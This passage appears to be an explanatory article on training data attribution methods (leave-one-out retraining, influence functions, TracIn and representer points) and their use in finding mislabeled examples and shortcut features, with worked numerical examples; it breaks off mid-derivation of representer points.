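# Influence functions and training-example explanations for finding shortcuts and mislabeled data

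## Explaining a prediction by the examples a model learned from

Training data attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by pointing to the data the model learned from. For a given prediction, they assign each training example an influence score, a number that expresses how much the example affected the prediction. More familiar explanation methods highlight the pixels or words of the input that weighed most in the result, but they disregard the training data, as Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues point out in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024).

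The main attribution methods for neural networks are influence functions, TracIn and representer points. Influence functions estimate what would change if one training example were missing. TracIn adds up the effect an example had each time the training process used it. Representer points come from writing the output of a network's last layer as a sum over training examples. From the start, one purpose of this kind of analysis was to find bad data. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), early work on linear regression looked for the single data point most likely to be an outlier, because one such point can pull the fitted line away from the rest of the data.

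### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into "spam" and "normal". It learns from labeled examples. In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a labeled example consists of features (the input values) and a label (the answer). For a simple spam filter, the features might be counts of the words in the email.

The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple spam filter may have one parameter per word, positive for words that suggest spam and negative for words that suggest ordinary mail. A neural network has far more parameters, and they don't have such readable meanings. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a network with 6,963,081 parameters to read chest X-rays.

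Training searches for good values of these parameters, using the loss to measure how bad the current values are. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. For classifiers, the most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If a filter gives an email labeled spam a 90% chance of being spam, the loss on that email is about 0.1. If it gives the same email a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.3.

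For each parameter, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training program uses it to shift every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of examples. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, one pass through the data takes 20 steps, and training usually takes many passes.

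All the training examples act on the same parameters. Each parameter in the finished model is the sum of many small shifts, but the model contains no record of which example caused which shift, so an attribution method has to reconstruct that connection.

### Leave-one-out retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, frame the problem as a counterfactual: how would this prediction differ if this example had not been in the training data? The question has a direct answer. Delete the example, train the model again in the same way, and measure the change. This is leave-one-out retraining, and for a training example *z* and a case *z′* whose prediction needs explaining, it gives

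influence of *z* on *z′* = (loss on *z′* after training without *z*) − (loss on *z′* after training on everything).

An example is a proponent of the prediction if removing it raises the loss (a positive result) and an opponent if removing it lowers the loss (a negative result). Both terms depend on the label used to compute the loss, so the examples responsible for a wrong prediction are the opponents of the correct label.

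Statisticians have used this procedure for decades. In one of the founding papers, the dataset had 24 points, and fitting a small regression 24 more times takes very little computation. Modern networks require too much computation for this, because scoring every example means training one model per example plus one on the full data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) still gives the need for retraining as the reason researchers have largely developed attribution algorithms separately from the tests of those algorithms.

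Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. A single comparison cannot separate the effect of the missing example from this noise, so both runs must be repeated many times and averaged. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) calculates that reducing the standard deviation of an estimate to σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per example. A standard deviation of 0.1 therefore requires about a hundred runs per example, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a check on a small language model, GPT2-small, that covered only 50 deleted examples but required 2,550 training runs. Each of 50 random seeds required one model trained on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example.

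Feldman and Zhang reduced the compute needed for retraining by training each model on a random 70% of the data, then comparing the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. Each model therefore helps score every example. They still trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so most work in the field goes into formulas that estimate the score from gradients without retraining.

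Leave-one-out retraining also has a weakness that more computing would not fix. If the training data contain two copies of an example, deleting one changes little because the other remains, so each copy scores near zero even though the pair matters. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), who introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, object to the whole counterfactual on these grounds. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the general pattern, in which related examples have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. How much this matters depends on the fault one is looking for.

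### Wrong labels and shortcuts

A mislabeled example is a training example whose recorded label is wrong, such as a spam email that somebody marked as normal. Such errors are common, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, trace them to data that developers scrape from the web and have labeled by rules of thumb or by non-expert workers, with no budget for checking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) combined an automatic search with human checks on the test sets of ten well-known benchmarks and found that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

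Shortcuts are a different kind of fault. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The word can also mean the feature that the rule depends on, and it is used that way from here on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, call such a feature a spurious signal: an input feature that predicts the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generated the data. In one experiment, models had to estimate a patient's age group from X-rays of the hand. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag reading "MGH" only to the images of children before puberty, so a model could get that class right by finding the tag. To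 test for this, they added the tag to images of other classes, and they counted a model as reliant on it if the prediction flipped to the tagged class more than 85% of the time.

Shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. The standard example is a chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, in which 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Knowing which hospital an image came from therefore helped a great deal in predicting the diagnosis, and a network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of these images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of sick patients above healthy ones, a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. A network trained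 on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

That drop might have had other causes, so Zech and colleagues tested the suspected one. They built training sets of the same size and overall pneumonia rate, changing only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut made the model look better at the hospitals that supplied the training data and perform worse elsewhere.

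A training example that carries a shortcut is a confounded example, and its label is usually correct. The children in the tagged X-rays, for example, were below the age of puberty, as labeled. A reviewer who checks each label against its image will pass all of these X-rays, because the problem is a pattern across the dataset.

### Two ways to use the scores

Influence scores can help explain a suspicious prediction by identifying the training examples with the largest scores for it. Koh and Liang used hospital records to train a model to predict whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted. They first removed most of the young children from the training data, leaving only four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made mistakes on many children in the test data. For one such child, the scores were highest for the four children among some 20,000 training patients, and each was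 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Inspecting the model's weights had not revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the "child" feature. The four records were correct, but they were too few and unrepresentative.

The other way is to score every training example by its effect on the model's loss on that same example, which is called self-influence, and have a person check the highest-scoring examples first. This doesn't require a suspicious prediction to start from. Koh and Liang tested it on spam classification by flipping the labels of a random 10% of the training emails and simulating a reviewer who worked down the ranked list and corrected any flipped labels they found.

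An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning behind it. A spam email is marked as normal. A flexible model that trains on it will fit the wrong label and may give "normal" a probability of 95%, a loss of 0.05. If the model trains without it, all the other spam in the dataset leads the model to give "normal" perhaps 3%, a loss of 3.5. The self-influence is the difference, about 3.45. For an ordinary, correctly labeled email, the probability might be 99% with it and 98% without, a self-influence of 0.01. Garima and colleagues call a mislabeled example a strong proponent of itself, because little else in the data supports its label.

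Rare examples also have high self-influence, even when their labels are correct, so a person needs to check the examples that score highest. Feldman and Zhang define memorization as self-influence, measured by how much training on an example raises the chance that the model predicts its label correctly. They found that the high scorers were a mixture of atypical and mislabeled examples. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random group of the same size, so automatically deleting the highest-scoring examples would discard useful data along with the errors.

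Confounded examples, by contrast, should have low self-influence. If one tagged X-ray is left out of training, the model still learns from hundreds of others that the tag means a young child, so its prediction on the missing image hardly changes. The method that starts with a prediction, preferably on an image that carries the tag, is therefore more promising for finding shortcuts, although it runs into the difficulty with near-duplicates described above.

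### What has to hold for the explanation to help

Calculating a score leads to a better model only if the score is accurate, the faulty examples rank high, and a person who sees them recognizes the fault and acts on it.

The scores are accurate if deleting a high-scoring example would change the prediction. The formulas used to estimate this without retraining rely on assumptions, some of which are known to fail in deep networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

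A useful ranking matters because nobody will read through 50,000 entries. Accurate scores do not guarantee a useful ranking, since the exact leave-one-out score for each tagged X-ray could be close to zero. A useful ranking also does not prove that the scores are accurate, because mislabeled examples tend to stand out by many measures, including training loss, which Koh and Liang used as a baseline in their spam experiment. A method may therefore clean a dataset well but explain individual predictions poorly.

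Experiments on finding wrong labels often assume that a human reviewer will recognize the errors. Koh and Liang simulated a reviewer who never missed a flipped label. Garima and colleagues, who also planted their errors, say they assume that in practice a human would inspect the list and spot the mistakes. If a list contains 80% of the wrong labels and the reviewer recognizes half of those, the review removes 40% of the dataset's errors. Shortcuts are even harder to recognize. Adebayo and colleagues note that judging whether a feature is spurious requires knowledge of the subject, and in their user study none of the explanations they tested helped people who did not already know what to look for.

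Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment, then surveyed 31 model developers. They concluded that developers are a more natural audience for training-example explanations than the people who use a finished model, and that developers generally preferred groups of examples to single ones. Developers are also the ones who can fix the problems these explanations reveal. A wrong label takes a moment to correct, but if a model relies on a hospital tag in X-rays, somebody has to crop the tag out of the images, or find X-rays of the other classes that also carry it, and then retrain the model.

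## How influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example

Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of removing an example, but it takes one training run per example. An influence function estimates this effect from a single trained model, using gradients and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. It calculates how fast the parameters would change if the example's weight in the training loss changed very slightly, then extrapolates linearly to a weight of zero.

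### From robust statistics to neural networks

The method comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats an estimate as a function of the data and uses what is essentially its first derivative to study how sensitive the estimate is to such data. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces precursors of the idea to work by von Mises in the 1940s.

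Cook's *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977) showed how to calculate the effect of deleting one observation without refitting the regression. For linear regression the calculation is exact, and it requires only the observation's residual, which is the gap between its recorded and fitted values, and its leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the observation's inputs are unusual. Either can make an observation influential. In Cook's illustration, a point with a residual of 1 standard error and a leverage of 0.9 has the same overall effect as a point with a residual of 5.2 standard errors and a leverage of 0.25. In employment data for 1947 to 1962, Cook found that 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error but deleting 1951 changed the fit most, so a search for large errors alone would have missed the most influential year.

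Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, applied the approach to models beyond linear regression, for which the effect of deleting an example usually can't be computed exactly without refitting. Hammoudeh and Lowd credit them with proving the parameter formula derived in the next part. In 2017, Koh and Liang extended the formula from the model's parameters to its loss on a chosen test case, and borrowed techniques from optimization that made it practical to compute for models with many parameters.

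### Deriving the formula

Let *n* be the number of training examples, L(z, θ) the loss on example *z* with parameters θ, and R(θ) the average loss over the training set. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize R, so the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero.

Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε. Training would minimize R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead, and the parameters would end up at a slightly different place, θ̂ + Δ. The slope is zero there too:

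∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The unknown is Δ. Since Δ is small when ε is small, each gradient at the new place is roughly the gradient at the old place plus the curvature times Δ. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor expansion, and it turns the condition into

∇R(θ̂) + H Δ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ ≈ 0

where H is the Hessian of the average loss at θ̂ and ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the Hessian of the loss on *z* alone. The first term is zero because θ̂ is a minimum. The last term multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so it is much smaller than the others and the derivation drops it. That leaves H Δ ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ̂), and multiplying both sides by the inverse of H gives

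Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

So for each unit of extra weight, the parameters move by minus the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. The chain rule converts this movement into a change in the loss on a test case *z′*: multiply Δ by the gradient of that loss. Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*n*. The two minus signs cancel:

predicted change in the loss on *z′* = (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

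A positive result means the example is a proponent, as it does with leave-one-out retraining. Many papers instead report the effect of adding weight to an example, and Zhu and Cangelosi note that a positive number then means the example is harmful.

### What each factor contributes

The gradient of the training example is usually large when the model fits that example badly. In logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature and class, the gradient for a two-class problem is the example's features multiplied by the probability the model gives to the wrong class. This multiplier is 0.01 if an email filter gives the recorded label a probability of 99%, and 0.95 if it gives the label 5%. High-loss examples therefore have more influence, and Koh and Liang point out that this can let outliers dominate the parameters. The gradient of the test case is also small when the model's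 prediction is confident and correct, so all training examples have small influence scores for that prediction.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training points to the removal of *z*. Suppose a linear model with squared loss is trained on 100 emails, where 50 contain a common word, two contain a rare word, and none contain both. Two emails with equal residuals, one from each group, have gradients of the same size. But 49 other emails constrain the common word's weight, while only one other constrains the rare word's. The formula divides the gradient by 50 for the common word and by 2 for the rare word, so it predicts that removing the email with the rare word will move that word's weight 25 times as far. The four children in the hospital readmission data probably owed much of their influence to the same effect.

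Koh and Liang tested whether these factors matter by leaving them out. They trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and scored the training images for their influence on one test image of a 7. Without the factor for training loss, many images with almost no influence received high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and any two images overlap somewhat. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were other 7s that the model treated as very different from the test image, so a search for the most similar training images would have missed them.

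### An example with five points

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. It predicts *y* = θ*x*, and its loss is half the squared error. All five training points have *x* = 1. Four are labeled 1, and the fifth is mislabeled −1. The best θ is the average of the labels, 0.6.

The gradient for each point is θ minus its label, which is 1.6 for the wrong point and −0.4 for each correct one. The Hessian of the average loss is 1, so removing the wrong point should move θ by 1.6/5 = 0.32, to 0.92. It actually moves θ by 0.40, to 1, because the four remaining labels average 1. For a test point with *x* = 1 and the label 1, the gradient is −0.4, and the predicted change in loss is −0.4 × 0.32 = −0.128. The table compares these and other predictions with the results of refitting the model.

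| Change | Predicted | Real |
|---|---|---|
| θ, after removing the wrong point | +0.32 | +0.40 |
| Loss on the test point, after removing the wrong point | −0.128 | −0.08 |
| Loss on the wrong point itself, after removing it | +0.512 | +0.72 |
| θ, after removing one correct point | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Loss on the test point, after removing one correct point | +0.032 | +0.045 |

All the signs are right. The wrong point is an opponent of the test point's label, and each correct point is a proponent. The wrong point also has the largest self-influence in size. Koh and Liang leave the factor 1/*n* out of their scores because it is the same for every example. On that scale, self-influence has size 2.56 for the wrong point and 0.16 for each correct one. The ratio is 16, the same as for the real changes, 0.72 and 0.045.

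The two estimates are the wrong size for different reasons. The predicted change in θ is too small because the formula uses the Hessian of all five points, including the removed one. The total loss has a curvature of 5 with all five points and 4 with the remaining four. Dividing 1.6 by 4 gives the correct change, 0.40. This is called a Newton step, and it is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is here. The predicted change in the test loss is too large because the formula extends the slope at θ = 0.6 in a straight line, whereas the real loss curve flattens as θ approaches 1. The test loss starts at 0.08, so a fall of 0.128 would make it negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Computing the loss directly at the predicted θ of 0.92 gives a change of −0.077, close to the real −0.08.

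Newton steps take a lot of computation for large models because each deletion needs a new inverse Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for the missing example with less computation by dividing its estimated effect on the parameters by 1 minus its leverage, the same quantity that Cook used. In the five-point example, the leverage is 0.2, so the estimate of 0.32 becomes 0.32/0.8 = 0.40. In tests with logistic regression on images, text and sound, the rescaled estimates were close to the real effects in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated them. The same was true when they added a mislabeled image, such as an automobile labeled as a truck, to the training data and predicted the effect of removing it.

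A large dataset doesn't guarantee a small error either. Among the 100 emails, the two with the rare word each have a leverage of 0.5, so the ordinary formula predicts only half of the real change when one of them is removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the ordinary and rescaled estimates agree when there are many more examples than parameters, or when training strongly penalizes large weights. Their paper on Newton steps proves that, for logistic regression on idealized data, the influence function's error from removing one example exceeds the Newton step's by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

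People who find a wrong label often want to correct it rather than delete the example. Koh and Liang's formula also covers this case, by moving weight from the example with its old label to a copy with the new one. For the five points, the difference between the two gradients is 1.6 − (−0.4) = 2, so the predicted move is 2/5 = 0.40. This time the prediction is exact, because all five points stay in the dataset and the Hessian does not change.

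### Computing the score without inverting the Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For the chest X-ray network, which has nearly 7 million parameters, the matrix has about 48 trillion entries and takes up roughly 190 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Koh and Liang avoid this by never forming the matrix. They first compute the product of the inverse Hessian and the test case's gradient, which is a single vector with one entry per parameter. The dot product of that vector with each training example's gradient then gives that example's score for the test case. The remaining difficulty is computing the vector without the inverse.

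A method that Pearlmutter published in 1994 makes this possible by multiplying a Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the vector, so a program can calculate it directly. Two kinds of algorithm can then recover the inverse by repeating this multiplication.

One way to compute H⁻¹*v*, where *v* is the gradient of the test case, is the method of conjugate gradients, which treats the inversion as a search for a minimum. H⁻¹*v* is the vector *t* that minimizes ½ *t*ᵀH*t* − *v*ᵀ*t*, because the slope of this expression, H*t* − *v*, is zero exactly when H*t* = *v*. The algorithm reaches the exact minimum in at most as many steps as there are parameters and usually comes close much sooner. However, each step requires a pass through the whole training set. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues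 (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the method tends to perform poorly when each step uses only a random part of the data.

The alternative is stochastic estimation, using an algorithm known as LiSSA. It is based on a series that also works for ordinary numbers. For a number *a* between 0 and 1,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

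For *a* = 0.5, the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2. With a Hessian in place of *a*, each further term takes one more multiplication. Each multiplication can use the Hessian of one random example or a small batch, and averaging several runs reduces the noise. The series converges only if the curvature is not too large, so in practice the program scales the loss down first.

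The total converges more slowly when the curvature is lower. When *a* is 0.5, seven terms bring the total within 1% of the answer. When *a* is 0.01, the answer is 100, but the total is only about 63 after 100 terms and takes about 460 to come within 1%. A large network has directions of very different curvature, so the method can need thousands of steps, as Wang and colleagues report. Stopping early underestimates the contribution of the flattest directions most. Wang and colleagues found that these directions are essential for good influence estimates, so the number of steps affects the scores as well as the running time.

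Even after this calculation, finding the most influential examples still requires the gradient of every training example. *LoRIF* identifies storing or recomputing these gradients as a separate bottleneck. For 50,000 examples and a network the size of the X-ray model, the gradients would take up about 1.4 terabytes.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Inverting a Hessian means dividing by the curvature in each direction. In a neural network, the curvature in some directions is zero or close to it, so the division is impossible or produces enormous numbers. Training also often stops before it reaches a minimum, so the curvature in other directions may be negative, and dividing by it gives the wrong sign.

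Damping adds a small constant, usually written λ, to the Hessian's diagonal, which raises the curvature by λ in every direction. If a gradient has a component of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 0.001, dividing by the curvature gives 100, but with a damping of 0.01 the result is about 9. If the curvature is 1, the same damping only changes the result from 0.1 to 0.099. Damping therefore mostly shrinks the contribution of flat directions. It also changes what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their trained values. In the five-point example, a damping of 1 would halve the predicted move, from 0.32 to 0.16.

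There is no general rule for choosing the damping constant. Hammoudeh and Lowd call it problematic to tune because there may be no true answer to compare the scores with. They also cite several studies in which the calculation diverged when the constant was too small.

Damping also has to be larger than the strongest downward curvature, or some directions will still have the wrong sign. Most recent work avoids this difficulty by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two parts, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and one from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part, treating the outputs as a linear function of the parameters.

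A model with one parameter *w* shows the difference. Let its output be *w*², its target 1, and its loss half the squared error. The second derivative of the loss is 4*w*² + 2(*w*² − 1), and the Gauss-Newton part is 4*w*². At *w* = 0.5, the Gauss-Newton part is 1, but the full second derivative is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which would reverse the sign of the influence score. At *w* = 1, where the output equals the target, both are 4.

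For the usual loss functions, the Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature. It can still be flat in some directions, so researchers add damping to it as well, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this as standard practice. In *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the part of the Hessian left out of the Gauss-Newton matrix may contain useful information. That part vanishes when the model fits every training example almost perfectly, but examples the model fits badly, which may include the mislabeled ones, can make it large. On small networks trained to read handwritten digits, they found that closer approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, which was not obvious in advance because the influence formula is itself an approximation.

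### Koh and Liang's checks against retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining on MNIST, starting with a logistic regression that had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. They chose a test image that the model had misclassified and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They removed each of these in turn, retrained the model and measured the loss on the test image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. Stochastic estimation with ten runs of 5,000 steps each was also accurate. Each step used one random training image, so the calculation did not need the whole training set. A single run gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential images.

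They then tried a small convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. Because they had to retrain it many times, they used only a tenth of the training images and 2,616 parameters. The network had not fully converged after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so they added a damping term of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

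That result showed that the formula could be useful even when its assumptions failed, and it did much to bring influence functions into deep learning. But the test was fairly easy. After removing an image, Koh and Liang trained the network for another 30,000 steps from its existing parameters instead of starting again from random values. This eliminated the differences between random starts and measured the kind of nearby change that the formula describes. The correlation could also be high even if every prediction were too small by the same factor. Later researchers often found a much weaker match with retraining in larger networks.

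### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a strictly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction and so has a single minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't, because they often have more parameters than training examples and many different settings fit the data equally well. For such networks, the formula can describe how the current solution would shift, but a new training run might reach a different solution.

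The loss must also have second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested what happens without them on a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. Applied directly, the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they replaced the corner with a very tight curve for the influence calculation, without retraining the original model, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones.

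The derivation assumes that training has converged, so the gradient of the training loss is zero. If training stopped early, removing an example and continuing to train would change the parameters partly through the extra training. Koh and Liang show that, for a single Newton step close to a minimum, this part of the change is about the same whichever example is removed, and the influence function captures the part that depends on the example. The scores can therefore still help compare examples in a model that has not quite converged.

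Finally, the change must be small. To estimate the effect of removing several examples, the formula adds their scores, and the error grows with the size of the group. In the five-point example, the predicted drop in θ from removing one correct point is 0.08, and the actual drop is 0.10. For two, three and four correct points, the predicted drops are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32, but the actual drops are about 0.27, 0.60 and 1.60. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a follow-up study by Koh and others in which added scores also underestimated the effect of related groups in real data, although they usually ranked the groups well. Koh and Liang left open how to handle larger changes, such as estimating how all the patients from one hospital affect a model. A shortcut that appears in hundreds of X-rays raises the same difficulty.

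## How TracIn and representer points score training examples

TracIn and representer points avoid the inverse Hessian that influence functions require. TracIn divides the change in a test example's loss during training among the training examples, while representer points divide the trained model's output among them. Neither method estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining, so an example's score does not measure how much the prediction would change if that example were deleted.

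### Crediting each step of training

Garima and colleagues begin with an idealized training run that uses one example per step. Each step changes the parameters and therefore also changes the loss on the test case. The ideal TracIn score of an example *z* for a test case *z′* adds up the changes that came from *z*:

ideal TracIn score = sum, over every step that used *z*, of (loss on *z′* before the step − loss on *z′* after it)

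Proponents again have positive scores and opponents negative ones. The scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the fall in test loss over training, because the loss after one step is also the loss before the next, so the values in between cancel.

Suppose the model with five points starts with θ at 0, the step size is 0.5, and training uses each point once, with the mislabeled point second. Each step then moves θ halfway to the label of the point used. The test point again has *x* = 1 and the label 1.

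| Step | Label of the point used | θ after the step | Test loss after the step | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0.500 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | +0.375 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.250 | 0.781 | −0.656 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.195 | +0.586 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.049 | +0.146 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.844 | 0.012 | +0.037 |

The credits add up to 0.488, the fall in loss from 0.500 to 0.012. The four correct points are identical, but their credits range from 0.037 to 0.586 only because of the order in which they were used. The point used just after the wrong one gets the most credit because there was more loss to remove. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in real networks, the scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude.

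The ideal score also has two practical problems. Computing it requires choosing the test case before training begins, and the definition gives no way to divide a batch's effect among its examples.

### From steps to checkpoints

Gradients solve the problem of batches. If a step is small, the change in the test loss is roughly the gradient of that loss times the change in the parameters. In plain gradient descent, the change in the parameters is the training example's gradient times minus the step size η. This gives

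fall in the loss on *z′* ≈ η ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers the loss on the test case. A batch update uses the average of the examples' gradients, so the formula splits into one term per example.

The approximation ignores the curvature of the test loss. For the first step in the table, it predicts a fall of 0.5, but the real fall is 0.375. With a step size of 0.05, it predicts a fall of 0.05, and the real fall is 0.049. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits. The predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.978 over the training steps and 100 test images.

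Replaying every step of a long training run would still take too much computing and storage. The version of TracIn that people use therefore needs only a few checkpoints θ₁, θ₂, … and the step size at each:

TracIn score = η₁ ∇L(z′, θ₁) · ∇L(z, θ₁) + η₂ ∇L(z′, θ₂) · ∇L(z, θ₂) + …

This formula scores every training example at every checkpoint, whether or not a recent batch contained it, so identical examples now get identical scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider these scores closer to the average over many training runs than those from the step-by-step version, and they cite work in which the formula routinely did better.

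Suppose each step now uses all five points at once. With a step size of 0.5, θ moves from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.45, and training saves a checkpoint at each value. The test point's gradients there are −0.7 and −0.55, and the wrong point's are 1.3 and 1.45. The wrong point's score is 0.5 × (−0.7 × 1.3 − 0.55 × 1.45), or about −0.85. Each correct point's score is 0.5 × (0.7² + 0.55²), or about +0.40.

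These scores have the right signs, but they no longer add up to the fall in the test loss, which was 0.35. They sum to 0.73, or 0.15 after dividing by the batch size, a step the checkpoint formula leaves out. Most of the remaining difference arises because no checkpoint covers the start of training, when the loss fell fastest. The checkpoint scores are therefore useful for ranking examples, but they don't measure exactly how much each one changed the test loss.

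### Choosing checkpoints and layers

Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and more of them where it falls faster. The loss fluctuates at the beginning of training, and after convergence the gradients are too small to add much. On the digit network, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. Different checkpoints also rank different classes highest, probably because the network learns some classes earlier than others.

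Hammoudeh and Lowd see another advantage in scoring examples over the course of training. An example may shape the model early on but have almost no loss by the end. Its final gradient is then tiny, so a method that uses only the final parameters scores it near zero. This could happen with tagged X-rays if the network learns early that the tag means a young child and then fits those images with confidence.

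The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Many networks are trained with optimizers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter and carries over part of earlier steps. Garima and colleagues expect the same practical formula to work for these optimizers too. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that matching them closely would require significant changes and make TracIn less simple.

The user must also choose which parameters to include. Using only the last layer saves a lot of computation, because the dot product of two gradients there is the product of two shorter dot products, one between the errors at the output and one between the features entering the layer. Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to ImageNet using only the last layer and three checkpoints.

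They also compressed the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which preserves dot products on average, and reduced each ImageNet gradient to 1,472 numbers. At that size, the gradients of 50,000 examples would take about 0.3 gigabytes per checkpoint, compared with 1.4 terabytes for the full gradients of the chest X-ray network. The stored gradients can be reused for any number of test cases.

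### Why near-duplicates keep their credit

Suppose a training set consists of 100 identical points with *x* = 1 and the label 1. Deleting any one of them leaves the best θ at 1, so every leave-one-out score is zero. TracIn instead divides the fall in test loss, from 0.5 to almost zero, among all 100 points. If each step uses the whole dataset, each point gets about 0.005.

TracIn can credit each of hundreds of tagged X-rays for the same prediction, which matters for finding shortcuts, though other images may still score higher. Because TracIn describes only one training run, an example's score does not show what the model would have learned without that example.

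### Representer points

In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) write a network's output as a sum with one term per training example. They treat everything below the last layer as a fixed procedure that turns an input into a list of features, *f*. The last layer multiplies these features by a weight matrix, W, to give each class a score, which the network converts to a probability.

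Their theorem has two conditions. Training must minimize the average loss plus a penalty λ‖W‖² on large last-layer weights, and it must have reached a stationary point, where the gradient with respect to W is zero. Let *e*ᵢ be the derivative of the loss on training example *i* with respect to the class scores. The gradient with respect to W is zero when

(1/n) Σ eᵢ fᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0

Solving for W gives

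W = Σ αᵢ fᵢᵀ, where αᵢ = −eᵢ / (2λn)

The penalty is essential because without it W would not appear in this equation. The weights are now a sum over the training examples, and so is the output for a test case with features *f*ₜ:

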